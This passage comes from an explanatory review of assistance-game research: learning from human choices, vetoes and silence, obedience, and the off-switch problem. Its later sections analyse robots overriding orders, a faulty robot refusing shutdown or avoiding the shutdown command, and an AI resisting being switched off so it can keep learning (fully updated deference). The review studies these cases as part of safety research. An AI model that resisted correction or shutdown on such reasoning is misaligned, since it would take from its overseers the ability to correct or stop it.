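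A robot that assumed the learner already knew what she wanted was worse than no help in four of the five cases. In a separate test, a robot that made the same assumption watched five choices and tried to infer the rewards. For three of the five learning strategies, its estimate ended up worse than the one it started with.

The robot trained for a mostly greedy learner helped with all four strategies that had room for improvement. A designer who doesn't know how users learn might therefore start with it. But a robot trained for the Gittins strategy harmed nearly every learner, so giving a robot some model of learning doesn't guarantee that it will help.

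### When the robot must give up a turn to see her choice

In the games above, the person makes a suggestion in every round, and the robot can then do something else. When robots help people in practice, the person can often show her choice only by carrying it out. Chan and colleagues compare three ways for the person and robot to interact.

| Interaction | What the robot sees | What observing her choice costs |
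|---|---|---|
| She suggests, the robot decides | Her suggestion in every round | Nothing, since the robot can override it |
| They take turns | Her choice in her own rounds | She gets whatever she picked |
| The robot acts or lets her act | Her choice only when the robot stands back | She gets whatever she picked, and the robot gives up the round |

Taking turns forces the robot to act early, when it knows little, and forces the person to act late, when the robot may already know the best option and she may still make mistakes. The last arrangement, which the paper calls preemptive, is the closest of the three to the laundry problem because the robot can choose when to let her act.

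The robots trained for the preemptive game tended to go through three phases. First they explored for her, picking options evenly so that she could form a good estimate of each. Then they let her choose and observed which option she picked. For the remaining rounds they picked that option themselves. Nobody programmed this sequence. Chan and colleagues noticed it in individual games, and they don't report how regular it was. A robot trained for a person who already knew the best option skipped the exploration.

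A small calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why exploring comes first. She again knows that black tea pleases her half the time. Green tea pleases her either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal probability, and she chooses black until she has tried green. The robot brews green tea for some number of mornings, lets her choose once, and then brews her choice for the rest of the 50 mornings. She chooses green if she has enjoyed more than half of the cups of green tea.

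| Cups of green tea first | Chance that her choice is right | Information in her choice | Cups she enjoys, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits | 25.0 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.28 bits | 29.4 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.52 bits | 30.6 |
| 7 | 97% | 0.79 bits | 31.0 |
| 15 | 99.6% | 0.96 bits | 30.2 |

If the robot lets her choose immediately, she picks black tea regardless of how much she would actually like green, so the robot gives up a turn and learns nothing. After she has had seven cups of green tea, the robot can learn enough from her choice to act on it. After fifteen, it learns more from her choice, but too few mornings are left to use that information.

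The laundry robot did not have this reason to act first, because its owner already knew her preference. When a person is still learning what she wants, the robot has to do some of the work first so that her choice can reveal her preference.

Preemptive interaction also removes much of the appeal of strategies that only communicate. If she only suggests a tea, she can name one she dislikes as a signal, and the robot will brew something better. But under preemptive interaction the robot sees her choice only by letting her make it, so she has to drink the tea she picks. If she follows win-stay-lose-shift, she leaves her favourite tea after every bad cup, and the robot can't correct the choice until the next round.

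Learning from her choices also uses up turns. Her choice in one round shows whether she enjoyed the cup in the round before, so to learn about every cup, the robot would have to let her make every choice and could never act on what it learned. She needs a strategy that gives good results and is also easy to interpret. In simulations of both the turn-taking and the preemptive games, less random strategies still did better, and the robot still lowered regret for the mostly greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and upper-credible-limit learners.

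*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) derives a similar sequence mathematically. In its model, a system recommends one option at a time and sees only whether the person accepts it. She rejects an option only when her experience makes her confident that another is better. She may accept one because she likes it or because she doesn't know enough about it yet, so the system learns more from a rejection than from an acceptance. The algorithm first collects enough acceptances for her to learn about the options, then eliminates each option she rejects until one is left.

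They also calculate that their system, which doesn't see the rewards, needs about ten times as many recommendations to cut the probability of ending up with the wrong option by a factor of ten. A system that sees the rewards needs only a fixed number of additional recommendations for the same reduction.

A robot can also observe a learner too late. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) studies an observer who sees choices without rewards and tries to recover how much better the learner believes one option is than another. This works while she is still exploring. Once she nearly always picks the same option, many different beliefs would produce the same behaviour, and a tiny error in the estimated choice probabilities leads to a large error in the inferred belief. Even a perfect observer recovers only what she believes, which may be wrong. If the robot first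 explores for her, her beliefs are more likely to be worth copying.

A learner who is good at finding the best option leaves little evidence about the others. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower limit on an observer's error in estimating an option's value. This limit shrinks only with the square root of the number of times she tries the option, so halving it takes four times as many tries. An efficient learner won't try an option that often if she already thinks it is poor. The robot doesn't need the missing evidence if it only has to know her favourite, but it does if her favourite may run out and it has to choose a substitute.

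### What the bandit leaves out

Chan and colleagues never tested their robots with people. In their bandit model, today's choice doesn't affect which options are available tomorrow or what they are worth. Someone rearranging a real desk has to move everything back before she can try the old layout again, so exploring takes more effort than in the model. The best option also stays the same for the whole game, so the robot can safely stop observing once it has found that option, but it would have to keep checking if her tastes changed.

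Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study repeated games in which a person's preferences can change, but she always knows her current one, and the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before the game begins. They prove that learning to assist has fundamental limits if preferences can change in response to play. A robot that shapes a person's experience may well cause such changes.

Early experience matters even when her true preferences are fixed. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a vicious circle in which a slight bias in early recommendations biases what the person learns, and her biased choices then push the next recommendations further in the same direction. They design a system that can still learn from her choices between pairs of items. The system's regret grows faster the more slowly she learns, and if she never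 works out her preferences, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their experiments used synthetic data.

### More help early, less help later

A robot can also plan with a model of how a person learns. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) fits a neural network to recordings of people learning a task. The network predicts how a person's internal model (for example, her idea of how a robot arm moves or which goal is best) changes after each thing she sees. The robot then treats her internal model as part of the state of the world and plans actions that will affect that model.

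In one simulation, a person steers a robot arm to put an object in one of three trays and hasn't noticed that only one has enough room. The arm moves by the average of her input and the robot's. The robot earns reward for completing the task and loses reward for departing from her input. A robot that accounts for her ability to learn pushes hard towards the right tray at first. Once she changes her mind, it can help less. A robot that treats her goal as fixed pushes too weakly to change it, and the two keep steering towards different trays until the robot switches to carrying out her commands. Planning for her learning improved performance on the task and reduced the help needed later.

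The early effort resembles the exploration phase in the bandit, because in both the robot gives up some immediate reward to improve her later choices. But Tian and colleagues assume that the robot already knows the right goal, an assumption that an assistance game does not allow. The assumption is reasonable when she is learning a fact, such as which tray has room. If the robot were wrong about what she wanted, the same method would use its early effort to lead her away from a correct preference. Tian and colleagues also warn that the robot may influence people in unintended ways if the model leaves out one of their biases, such as short-sightedness.

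They tested the method with ten people, using a model fitted to twelve others. Participants used hand gestures to steer a robot arm that drifted to one side. The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first so participants would notice it sooner. Their commands were significantly closer to optimal than when they practised without teaching, but they did not report learning faster or understanding the arm better. Each trial lasted only about a minute, and all participants had technical backgrounds.

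In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) tested a teaching system with 50 people on a simulated racetrack. The system compared how each person drove with and without strong assistance to find whether she was most ready to learn steering, braking or throttle control. It then gave her full control of that skill and kept helping with the other two. After five minutes of practice, these drivers had cut an average of 29 seconds from their lap times, compared with 11 seconds for people who practised alone. They also drove more smoothly and left their lane less often.

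Both experiments are good evidence that a robot can speed up human learning by choosing when and how to help. But they concern motor skills, where the right answer is known in advance, so they don't show that a robot can help people discover their own preferences.

### People who are still finding out

In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018), Pandya, Huang and colleagues had already run a bandit experiment with 52 people, who chose among six slot machines 30 times. An algorithm suggested a machine before each final choice. The experiment tested how help affects a human learner. It didn't test whether the algorithms could infer anything from choices alone, because they used the rewards.

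People playing alone had an average regret of 23. Two of the algorithms did about as well alone, with regrets of 23 and 22, but teams using the second did better by an average of 6 points. The second algorithm explored less as the game neared its end. A much weaker algorithm, with a regret of 36 alone, was about as good a teammate as the one with 23. An algorithm's own score therefore poorly predicted how much it helped, just as a person's own score did in the simulations of Chan and colleagues.

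Participants changed their minds to match a suggestion only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game. The suggestions mostly affected later choices. Without help, participants took 5.4 rounds on average to pick a machine the best helper would have suggested, but with its help they took fewer than two. A robot that judged its influence only by whether the person followed each suggestion immediately would miss most of that influence.

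When people don't yet have a preference, asking for one may not help. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. For each feature, participants could answer directly or ask for examples or a technical explanation. All of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

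The study didn't check whether these new preferences lasted or led to better purchases. Still, it limits the earlier argument for asking a person instead of watching her, because that argument assumed she could answer. Examples give a shopper something to base a preference on, as the robot's first cups of green tea do for the tea drinker.

Saracay and her co-authors also tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated users who could form some preferences only after seeing examples or explanations. None found the right item more than 56% of the time in any of three product categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start and 27.6% when it had five turns of conversation to help the user form them. Newer models may do better, but the gap shows that finding an item to match known preferences is a different skill from helping a person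 work out what she wants.

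## Leaving the person a veto: what permission, interruption and silence reveal

When the laundry robot stands back, it learns what the person wants, but she has to do the load. It can do the work and still get some of that evidence by deferring, which means proposing an action and letting her permit or stop it. If the robot holds up a shirt it is about to fold, she only has to nod or shake her head. Her answer is evidence about θ because it depends on what she wants.

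### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce deferring to a single decision. They were responding to the worry that a robot with almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In their game, the robot is considering one action, worth U to the person. She knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can do one of three things:

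- Act at once, bypassing her, which earns U.
- Switch itself off, which earns 0.
- Propose the action and wait. This earns U if she permits the action and 0 if she switches the robot off.

A rational person permits the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring earns max(U, 0). Without her, the robot can only compare the average value of acting with 0. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

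Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

If the robot would otherwise act, Δ is the average harm that the human's vetoes prevent. If it would otherwise switch itself off, Δ is the average benefit that her permission makes possible. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

This is the value of information, where the robot observes her decision. By a standard theorem, free information never has a negative expected value, since whoever receives it can always ignore it.

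The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose its belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Δ is then 0.40. If the mean rises to 1, the robot sees a 16% chance that the action is harmful, and Δ falls to 0.083. Halving the standard deviation to 0.5 lowers the chance of harm to about 2% and Δ to 0.004. Even a tiny downside to interrupting her would then outweigh the benefit of deferring.

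### When she might press the wrong button

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear objective and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

For a noisily rational person, the probability of permitting the action is 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). The table shows Δ for the same three beliefs.

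| Robot's belief about U | She never errs | β = 5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, deviation 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Mean 1, deviation 1 | 0.083 | 0.068 | −0.125 |
| Mean 1, deviation 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.010 | −0.23 |

A negative Δ is consistent with the theorem about free information, because a robot that defers has to obey the answer. In the middle row with β = 1, she stops the action 30% of the time, and in those cases it would still have been worth 0.41 on average. A robot that could treat her answer as advice would go ahead anyway and lose nothing by asking, so the loss of 0.125 comes from giving her a veto.

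For normal beliefs with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the incentive into two parts:

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(she overrides the robot's best guess)

The slope is how quickly her probability of permitting the action rises with U. The first term is what the robot gains because her overrides depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they were random. In the same example, the two terms are 0.178 and 0.303. If she pressed the button without regard to U, the first term would be zero and the robot would never gain by deferring.

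A designer could strengthen the incentive by making the robot less sure of what people want, but this has a cost. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerated uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, especially when it had many actions to choose from, because it also has to work out which action to propose. (A correctly calibrated robot still loses its reason to defer as it learns.)

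### Other kinds of error

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal belief and the noisily rational person. Their result uses the probabilities of good and harmful actions, the average benefit or harm of each, and how often she judges each kind correctly. A robot that would otherwise act should defer if

P(harmful) × P(she stops it, if harmful) × average harm > P(good) × P(she stops it, if good) × average benefit

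The left side is the harm her vetoes prevent, and the right side is the benefit they block. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of doing 2 units of harm. If she is equally accurate about good and harmful actions, the robot should defer to her when she is right more than two thirds of the time.

This result holds only if her mistakes are unrelated to how much is at stake, although Wängberg and colleagues present it as holding for any pattern of errors. Suppose that 15% of actions do 0.5 units of harm and 5% do 6.5, so the average harm is still 2. She stops all the serious ones and none of the minor ones, and she wrongly stops a quarter of the good actions. Since she is right about only a quarter of the harmful actions, the formula gives 0.10 units of harm prevented and 0.20 units of benefit blocked, so the robot should act. She actually prevents 0.325 units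 of harm, so the robot should defer. People may well be more careful when more is at stake, as the noisily rational model assumes, so the robot needs to know which mistakes she makes as well as how many.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns about the person before it decides whether to defer to her. She first compares pairs of options, such as two risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from her choices, then considers a new recipe that might be better than her usual one. In one version she makes random mistakes, and in another she can't tell similar options apart.

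In both versions, a robot that is certain of her tastes gains nothing by deferring. If she never errs, deferring and acting are equally good, and any penalty for communicating makes acting better. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes never deferred, while robots that kept a probability distribution sometimes did. Even a rough approximation of the distribution led to similar decisions.

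"The Off-Switch Game" concludes that systems without a measure of uncertainty risk disabling their own off switches. That conclusion goes further than the paper's result. The game treats acting without permission and disabling the switch as the same move, but a robot can act without asking first and still leave a person able to interrupt it.

### When the robot knows something she doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues give each of them private information. They prove that always deferring is still optimal if the robot's information adds nothing to the person's. Otherwise, the robot's best policy may be to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

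In one of their examples, an assistant writes code to delete files on a person's computer. She knows her operating system version, and the assistant knows which type of code it wrote. The table shows what running the code is worth in each of the six equally likely combinations. Not running it is worth 0.

| Her system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
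| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that she sees only the first digit of the version number. If the assistant always asks, she refuses on version 1, where the code is worth −0.75 on average, and agrees on version 2, for an average reward of 1. If the assistant ran type A code without asking, it would override her refusals on both 1.0 and 1.1, gaining 1 on the first but losing 2 on the second, so it should always ask.

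If the person can instead see the full version number and the assistant always asks, she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 1.1 and 2.0, for an average reward of 1.17. Running type A code without asking now changes the outcome only on 1.0, where it adds 1 to the reward. This raises the average to 1.33, so the best assistant stops asking about type A code. Her better information has made her refusals more precise, and the only refusal this simple rule now overrides is a mistaken one.

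Deferring also gives the person information. If the assistant asks only about type B code, she can infer from being asked that the code is type B. Garber and colleagues show that more information or more messages never reduce the reward when both sides play optimally, but they can make it optimal for the assistant to ask in more cases or in fewer.

The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) includes an example in which the person can send the assistant a one-bit message before it decides. Without that message, the assistant asks her less often, because she would approve some actions that only the assistant could recognise as harmful. In those cases it switches itself off instead, so an assistant that defers less can also act less.

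In another example, the assistant has three possible situations to report and is given a second message. It can then act without asking in the mildest situation and use its two messages to tell her which of the two dangerous ones has occurred. With the payoffs printed in the paper, always asking earns the same amount, but slightly raising one payoff breaks the tie. If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again. A designer who wants an assistant to defer should therefore aim for full reporting, since a slightly better channel may make it defer less.

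These results assume a single decision and free questions. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often such examples occur in practice.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. Suppose a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Grabbing it is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is failing, which she considers 30% likely. The average is +49, so she would permit it. The robot can see that the bracket is failing, but in this model it can only go ahead or ask, and asking carries a penalty of 100. If the robot expects her to agree based on that average, it has no reason to ask, so it goes ahead and the shelf collapses.

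If the person and the robot both understand that it asks only when it has seen a hazard, she can infer the hazard from the request. She stops the robot, and the loss is 100 instead of 840. If the robot asked about every shelf, she could not infer this.

### What a veto leaves out

A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information, and usually less. Suppose there are four ways to do a person's laundry, each equally likely to be her favourite, and she makes no mistakes and stops the robot whenever it chooses one of the other three.

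| What the robot does | What it sees | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Lets her do a load | The method she uses | 2 bits |
| Asks which method she wants | Her answer | 2 bits |
| Proposes one method and waits | Yes or no | 0.81 bits |
| Starts, with an even chance that she is watching | Interruption or silence | 0.20 bits |
| Acts while she is out | Nothing | 0 bits |

With four methods, the robot needs 2.25 proposals on average to find the one she wants, because a no to the first proposal still leaves three. A single answer is enough when there are only two methods.

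Permission can reveal even less than the table suggests. In the off-switch game, she permits any action that is better than the robot doing nothing. If she likes folded laundry but would much rather have it hung up, she will let the robot fold it every week. Her permission doesn't show which method she prefers, although the robot could have learned this by watching her do one load.

If Tong approves every request whatever her preferences are, the robot's belief about them never changes, even over many rounds. *The Oversight Game* (2025) repeats the robot's choice between acting and asking over many steps, and lets the person choose whether to oversee the robot or trust it. The original off-switch game is the special case in which the person always oversees the robot and can only permit the action or shut the robot down.

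Unlike watching, a veto can prevent a mistake the robot is about to make. If the robot is about to shrink a jumper, stopping it saves the jumper even if the robot never does laundry again. The off-switch game counts only this immediate benefit, because it ends after one decision. If the same preference matters again, the information in her answer has value beyond Δ. A veto is therefore a good safeguard once the robot has chosen an action, but a poor way for it to learn what it should have done instead.

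### Reading silence

Waiting for permission uses up time, so a robot may start work and rely on the person to interrupt. It then has to interpret her silence. Let p be its confidence that it is doing the right thing, and let w be the probability that she would interrupt if it were wrong. If she never interrupts when it is right, Bayes' rule gives

P(right | silence) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − w))

If the robot starts out 80% confident, her silence raises its confidence to 98% if w is 0.9 and to 89% if w is 0.5. If she is out of the house, w is 0 and the robot should stay at 80%, however well the work seems to be going.

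A robot can easily read too much into repeated silence. Suppose it is 80% confident in its guess, there is an even chance that she is watching, and she always interrupts a mistake she sees. If the chance that she is watching is independent for each of ten loads, ten silences raise the robot's confidence to 99.98%. But if she is either home all day or out all day, ten silences are no better evidence than one, and its confidence should rise only to 89%. A robot that wrongly treats the silences as independent will become almost certain of its guess even when the house is empty.

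A person may not step in even when she is watching. *MILE* (2025) presents a method for learning from interventions that models her decision to intervene as depending on what she expects the robot to do, how bad the outcome would be, and how much effort intervening takes. Her expectation matters because she has to decide before she sees the robot's next action. If she wrongly expects the robot to do the right thing, she may stay silent because she trusts it, so her silence is not evidence that the action is good.

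A calculation shows why effort matters. Suppose the probability that the person intervenes is 1/(1 + exp(−β(gap − effort))), where the gap is how much better her own action would be than the one she expects from the robot. Assume she predicts the robot's action correctly, and take β = 2, with a gap of 3 when the robot is wrong and 0 when it is right.

| Effort of intervening | Silence multiplies the odds that the robot is right by | Intervention multiplies the odds that it is wrong by |
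|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 202 |

If a person can stop the robot with one tap on a screen, her silence is strong evidence that nothing is wrong, while an interruption is weaker evidence of a problem, since she may stop it for a trivial reason. If she has to walk across the house to stop it, an interruption almost certainly means that something is wrong, but silence means little. A robot that needs to learn from silence should therefore be easy to stop.

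One cautious approach is to record no human action when the person is silent. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a training system that checks every 0.2 seconds whether the person accompanying the robot has taken control. The system records her action if she has, and otherwise leaves the human action blank and stores that step separately. This avoids wrongly recording that she would have done exactly what the robot did.

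In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote robot operation supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when its progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, according to a reference estimate of each action's quality. An interruption may therefore show that something has gone wrong more reliably than the correction shows what to do instead.

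The study also suggests a limit on what a robot can learn from silence. If people mainly watch for a lack of progress, they may interrupt a robot that moves smoothly towards the wrong goal less often than one that struggles towards the right goal.

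## When human actions stop being worth observing

Once a robot has watched a person do enough laundry, it learns nothing from watching her do another load. It can then do the laundry itself without asking or waiting for permission, as long as what it has learned is correct and remains so.

### Orders the robot no longer needs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders and decides whether to follow them. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and cost, and θ is the list of weights. In each round, the person orders an action, and the robot uses the order to update its belief about θ, then carries out the action it now thinks best. Its action has no effect on later rounds, so it never has to plan ahead.

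They measure the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it carries out the order, and its autonomy advantage:

autonomy advantage = E[ reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action ]

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, because it can only do better than its orders by disobeying some of them.

The simplified kitchen shows how obedience and the autonomy advantage change over time. A person orders bread or tomatoes, the right one is worth 2, and with β = 1 she orders the right one 88% of the time. The robot starts out treating both as equally likely to be right. It then goes with the majority of her orders so far and breaks ties in favour of the latest. This means it follows her first two orders and overrides the third only if that order contradicts both earlier ones, which happens about 10% of the time. Its third choice is right 96% of the time,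 for an autonomy advantage of 0.16. In the long run it learns what she wants and follows only her correct orders, so its obedience settles at 88% and its advantage at 0.24.

Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The optimal robot acts on the mean of its belief about θ, and its advantage is never negative. It obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If the robot's estimate of θ converges to the truth, its advantage approaches the highest possible value, and its obedience falls to the probability that the person's order is the best one.

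The simulations used 10 actions, 10 features and a person with β = 0.5. The robot acted on the single value of θ that best fitted the person's orders, which takes less computation than a full distribution over θ. Its advantage rose and its obedience fell, as the theorems predict. The advantage rose more slowly with less rational people, because their orders were noisier evidence, but it eventually reached a higher level.

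This simpler robot has two useful properties. It obeys her first order whenever some value of θ would make that order the best choice. It also acts the same way with the wrong value of β, which only rescales its estimate of θ and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A wrong β can change the optimal robot's actions, because β determines how heavily that robot weighs her orders against its prior.

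The robot in this model never has to give anything up to get information. The person keeps giving orders no matter how many it overrides, and she chooses them as though it might obey. In the kitchen example, the robot is right 98.6% of the time after five orders, so perfect knowledge would add less than 0.03 per round. If the effort of giving each order counted as a loss of 0.05, it would no longer be worth having her give one every round. The stand-back rule gives the same result for a robot that is nearly certain, and if the robot is right, assistance should end this way.

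### A missing feature looks like human error

The robot can also become certain of something false. Suppose 20% of a person's loads are delicate, and she wants those washed by hand and the rest by machine. Using the right method is worth 1 unit, and machine-washing a delicate load does 10 units of damage. The robot's model has a feature for speed but none for delicate fabric.

She never makes a mistake, and the robot sees her order the fast method 80% of the time and the slow one 20%. With β = 1, the model matches these frequencies exactly if the fast method is worth 1.39 more to her than the slow one and her orders for the slow one are mistakes. The robot therefore overrides every order to wash by hand, and it becomes more confident as it sees more orders. It earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 per load, while a robot that obeyed would earn 1, so its autonomy advantage is −2.2.

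Milli and colleagues found the same problem in their simulations. Robots that lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and their advantage could be negative, which they call "the rebellion regret". Robots with unnecessary features obeyed more than a robot with the correct model, but they still reached the maximum advantage eventually. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include any that might. A laundry robot that tracks both fabric and the day of the week will need more orders before it overrides any, but it can learn that only the fabric matters.

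They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks each one separately to see whether any θ in its model would make it the best choice. If too many orders fail, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

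But the test would not catch the laundry mistake. Every order passes, because an order to machine-wash makes sense if she likes speed and an order to wash by hand makes sense if she dislikes it. All her supposed mistakes involve delicate loads, which is evidence against the model, but the robot has no feature that would let it notice this pattern.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes another error that the test doesn't catch. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. The person keeps ordering the good one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the test and then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

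### A shutdown order that the robot has no reason to follow

The main examples in Carey's paper concern a sign error in the reward function. A robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programming error makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ instead.

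The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. If she then tells it to shut down, it has no reason to comply, because under its formula continuing is worth 2 or 54, depending on θ, and shutting down is worth 0. Continuing therefore looks best whatever the robot believes about θ. Since it assumes that she usually orders the best action, it can only treat a shutdown order as a random mistake, and it learns nothing about θ from it. If θ is actually 1, continuing earns −50. This happens in 5% of games and lowers her expected reward by 2.5. Since no game can earn more than 2, her expected reward is negative whatever she does.

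Carey then tries several repairs.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best expected reward for the person |
|---|---|---|
| It decides for itself whether to shut down | Continues | Negative |
| Separate code forces it to shut down on command | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but it can avoid the place where the command works | Avoids that place | Negative |
| The same, plus a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, and so does a correct robot | 0 |
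| The same, plus compensation for shutting down, when avoidance has a small cost | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same compensation, when avoidance has a small benefit | Avoids that place | Negative |

The theorem that autonomy never hurts doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the robot's belief is correct given the evidence. Carey points out that a shutdown button is meant for the cases where such assumptions have failed. He recommends a small shutdown module that designers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove. As the table shows, forcing the robot to obey the shutdown command is relatively easy, but keeping it from avoiding the command is still an unsolved problem.

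### The problem of fully updated deference

A correctly programmed robot may have the same incentive if it expects to learn everything it needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-invented the assistance game.

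The article imagines a powerful AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and someone reaches for the off switch. Suppose that pursuing the right objective is worth 1 to the AI, pursuing a wrong one is worth 0, and people left to themselves would achieve 0.6. (These numbers are not in the article.) Guessing at the start is worth 0.33, so letting itself be switched off is better than guessing. But the AI could also refuse, keep studying people until it knows which objective is right, and then pursue it. This is worth 1 minus any value lost by studying them, so being switched off is the best choice only if that loss is above 0.4.

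The AI's calculation is the same even if people want none of the three. It will find the objective that best fits their behaviour and pursue it. Because it can predict this, it has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain.

The original off-switch game excludes this option because the robot can learn what the person thinks only by letting her decide, and the game then ends. In Yudkowsky's argument, the AI has time and a way to learn while staying in control.

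Russell makes three main replies. First, an AI should start with a broad prior that gives every possible objective a nonzero probability. It will then converge gradually on the truth, and in the meantime it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. On this view, the paperclip example works only because the prior excludes everything people really want.

Second, continuing to observe is an action that people might object to, for example because it uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line. Unless the AI is certain that observing is harmless, it should ask. This shows that the AI should listen to objections, but not that it should obey them, because an AI that treats a refusal as advice gets the same information and can still decide for itself.

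Third, Russell argues that an almost correct objective would be good enough. If the prior excludes the true objective but includes one that is 0.1% different, people still get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. This follows if "0.1% different" means that pursuing the wrong objective loses 0.1% of the utility, but not if it means only that the two objectives agree in 99.9% of the cases observed so far. The laundry robot's model matched the owner's preferences on 80% of loads, yet following it was worse than leaving the laundry undone.

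Yudkowsky answers that an AI can stop learning while it is still uncertain. It stops when it expects to gain less from more information than it would lose by gathering it, and then acts on the average of its remaining beliefs. He expects that average to be far from what people value if the AI uses any learning rule that anyone can currently write down. An AI with a perfect rule would not need correcting, but if the rule left something out, the AI would not let anyone add it.

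Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky is right that a robot that defers only to learn has no reason to defer once it expects to learn nothing more, or to learn just as well without deferring. Russell is right that this does no harm if the robot has learned the truth, because it is then correct to judge that switching it off would be a loss. So a broad prior and a correct model of the human would solve the problem, but a designer has to get both right in advance.

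The evidence suggests that this is difficult. The simulated robots of Milli and colleagues went wrong because of a few missing features, even though the robots modeled human mistakes correctly. And giving the truth a probability above zero may not be enough if the robot gets little evidence before it acts. Suppose the pragmatic robot in the block-building task of Lazarski and Fisac gives the low shape a starting probability of 1%. By their formulas, one block from a careful person (β = 10) raises that to only about 2%, and she would need a β of about 270 to raise it to 50%. More rounds would help, but a robot that gives the low shape only 2% may do something irreversible in the first round.

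A household robot that can ruin only a few jumpers can reasonably rely on a broad prior, but for a powerful system, a broad prior is too weak a safeguard to replace a shutdown mechanism that works whatever the system believes.

### Behaviour that fits opposite wishes

Part of the difficulty is deciding which behaviour reflects a preference. In the Astral Codex Ten article, the writer describes rewriting it several times and asks whether this reveals a preference for writing and deleting articles while cursing at the keyboard. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't answer such questions.

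They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns her reward function into actions. The robot sees only the actions. Suppose she hangs up every load of laundry. At least three combinations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry hung up | Picks the best option | Hangs it up |
| Laundry folded | Picks the worst option | Hangs it up |
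| Neither in particular | Follows a fixed habit | Hangs it up |

Once the robot knows that she always hangs up her laundry, it can predict her next choice perfectly under all three explanations. Her choice therefore provides no information about what she wants, and watching it has no value. Changing the situation doesn't help either. The ideal environments of Kleine Büning and colleagues identify a person's rewards only under the assumption that she responds optimally, and a person who always picks the worst option will do so in every environment.

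If the robot folds all the laundry, it may get every load wrong, and the same is true if it hangs everything up. If it folds half and hangs half, it gets half the loads wrong whichever the human wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the human's behaviour makes the robot's regret at least half the maximum possible.

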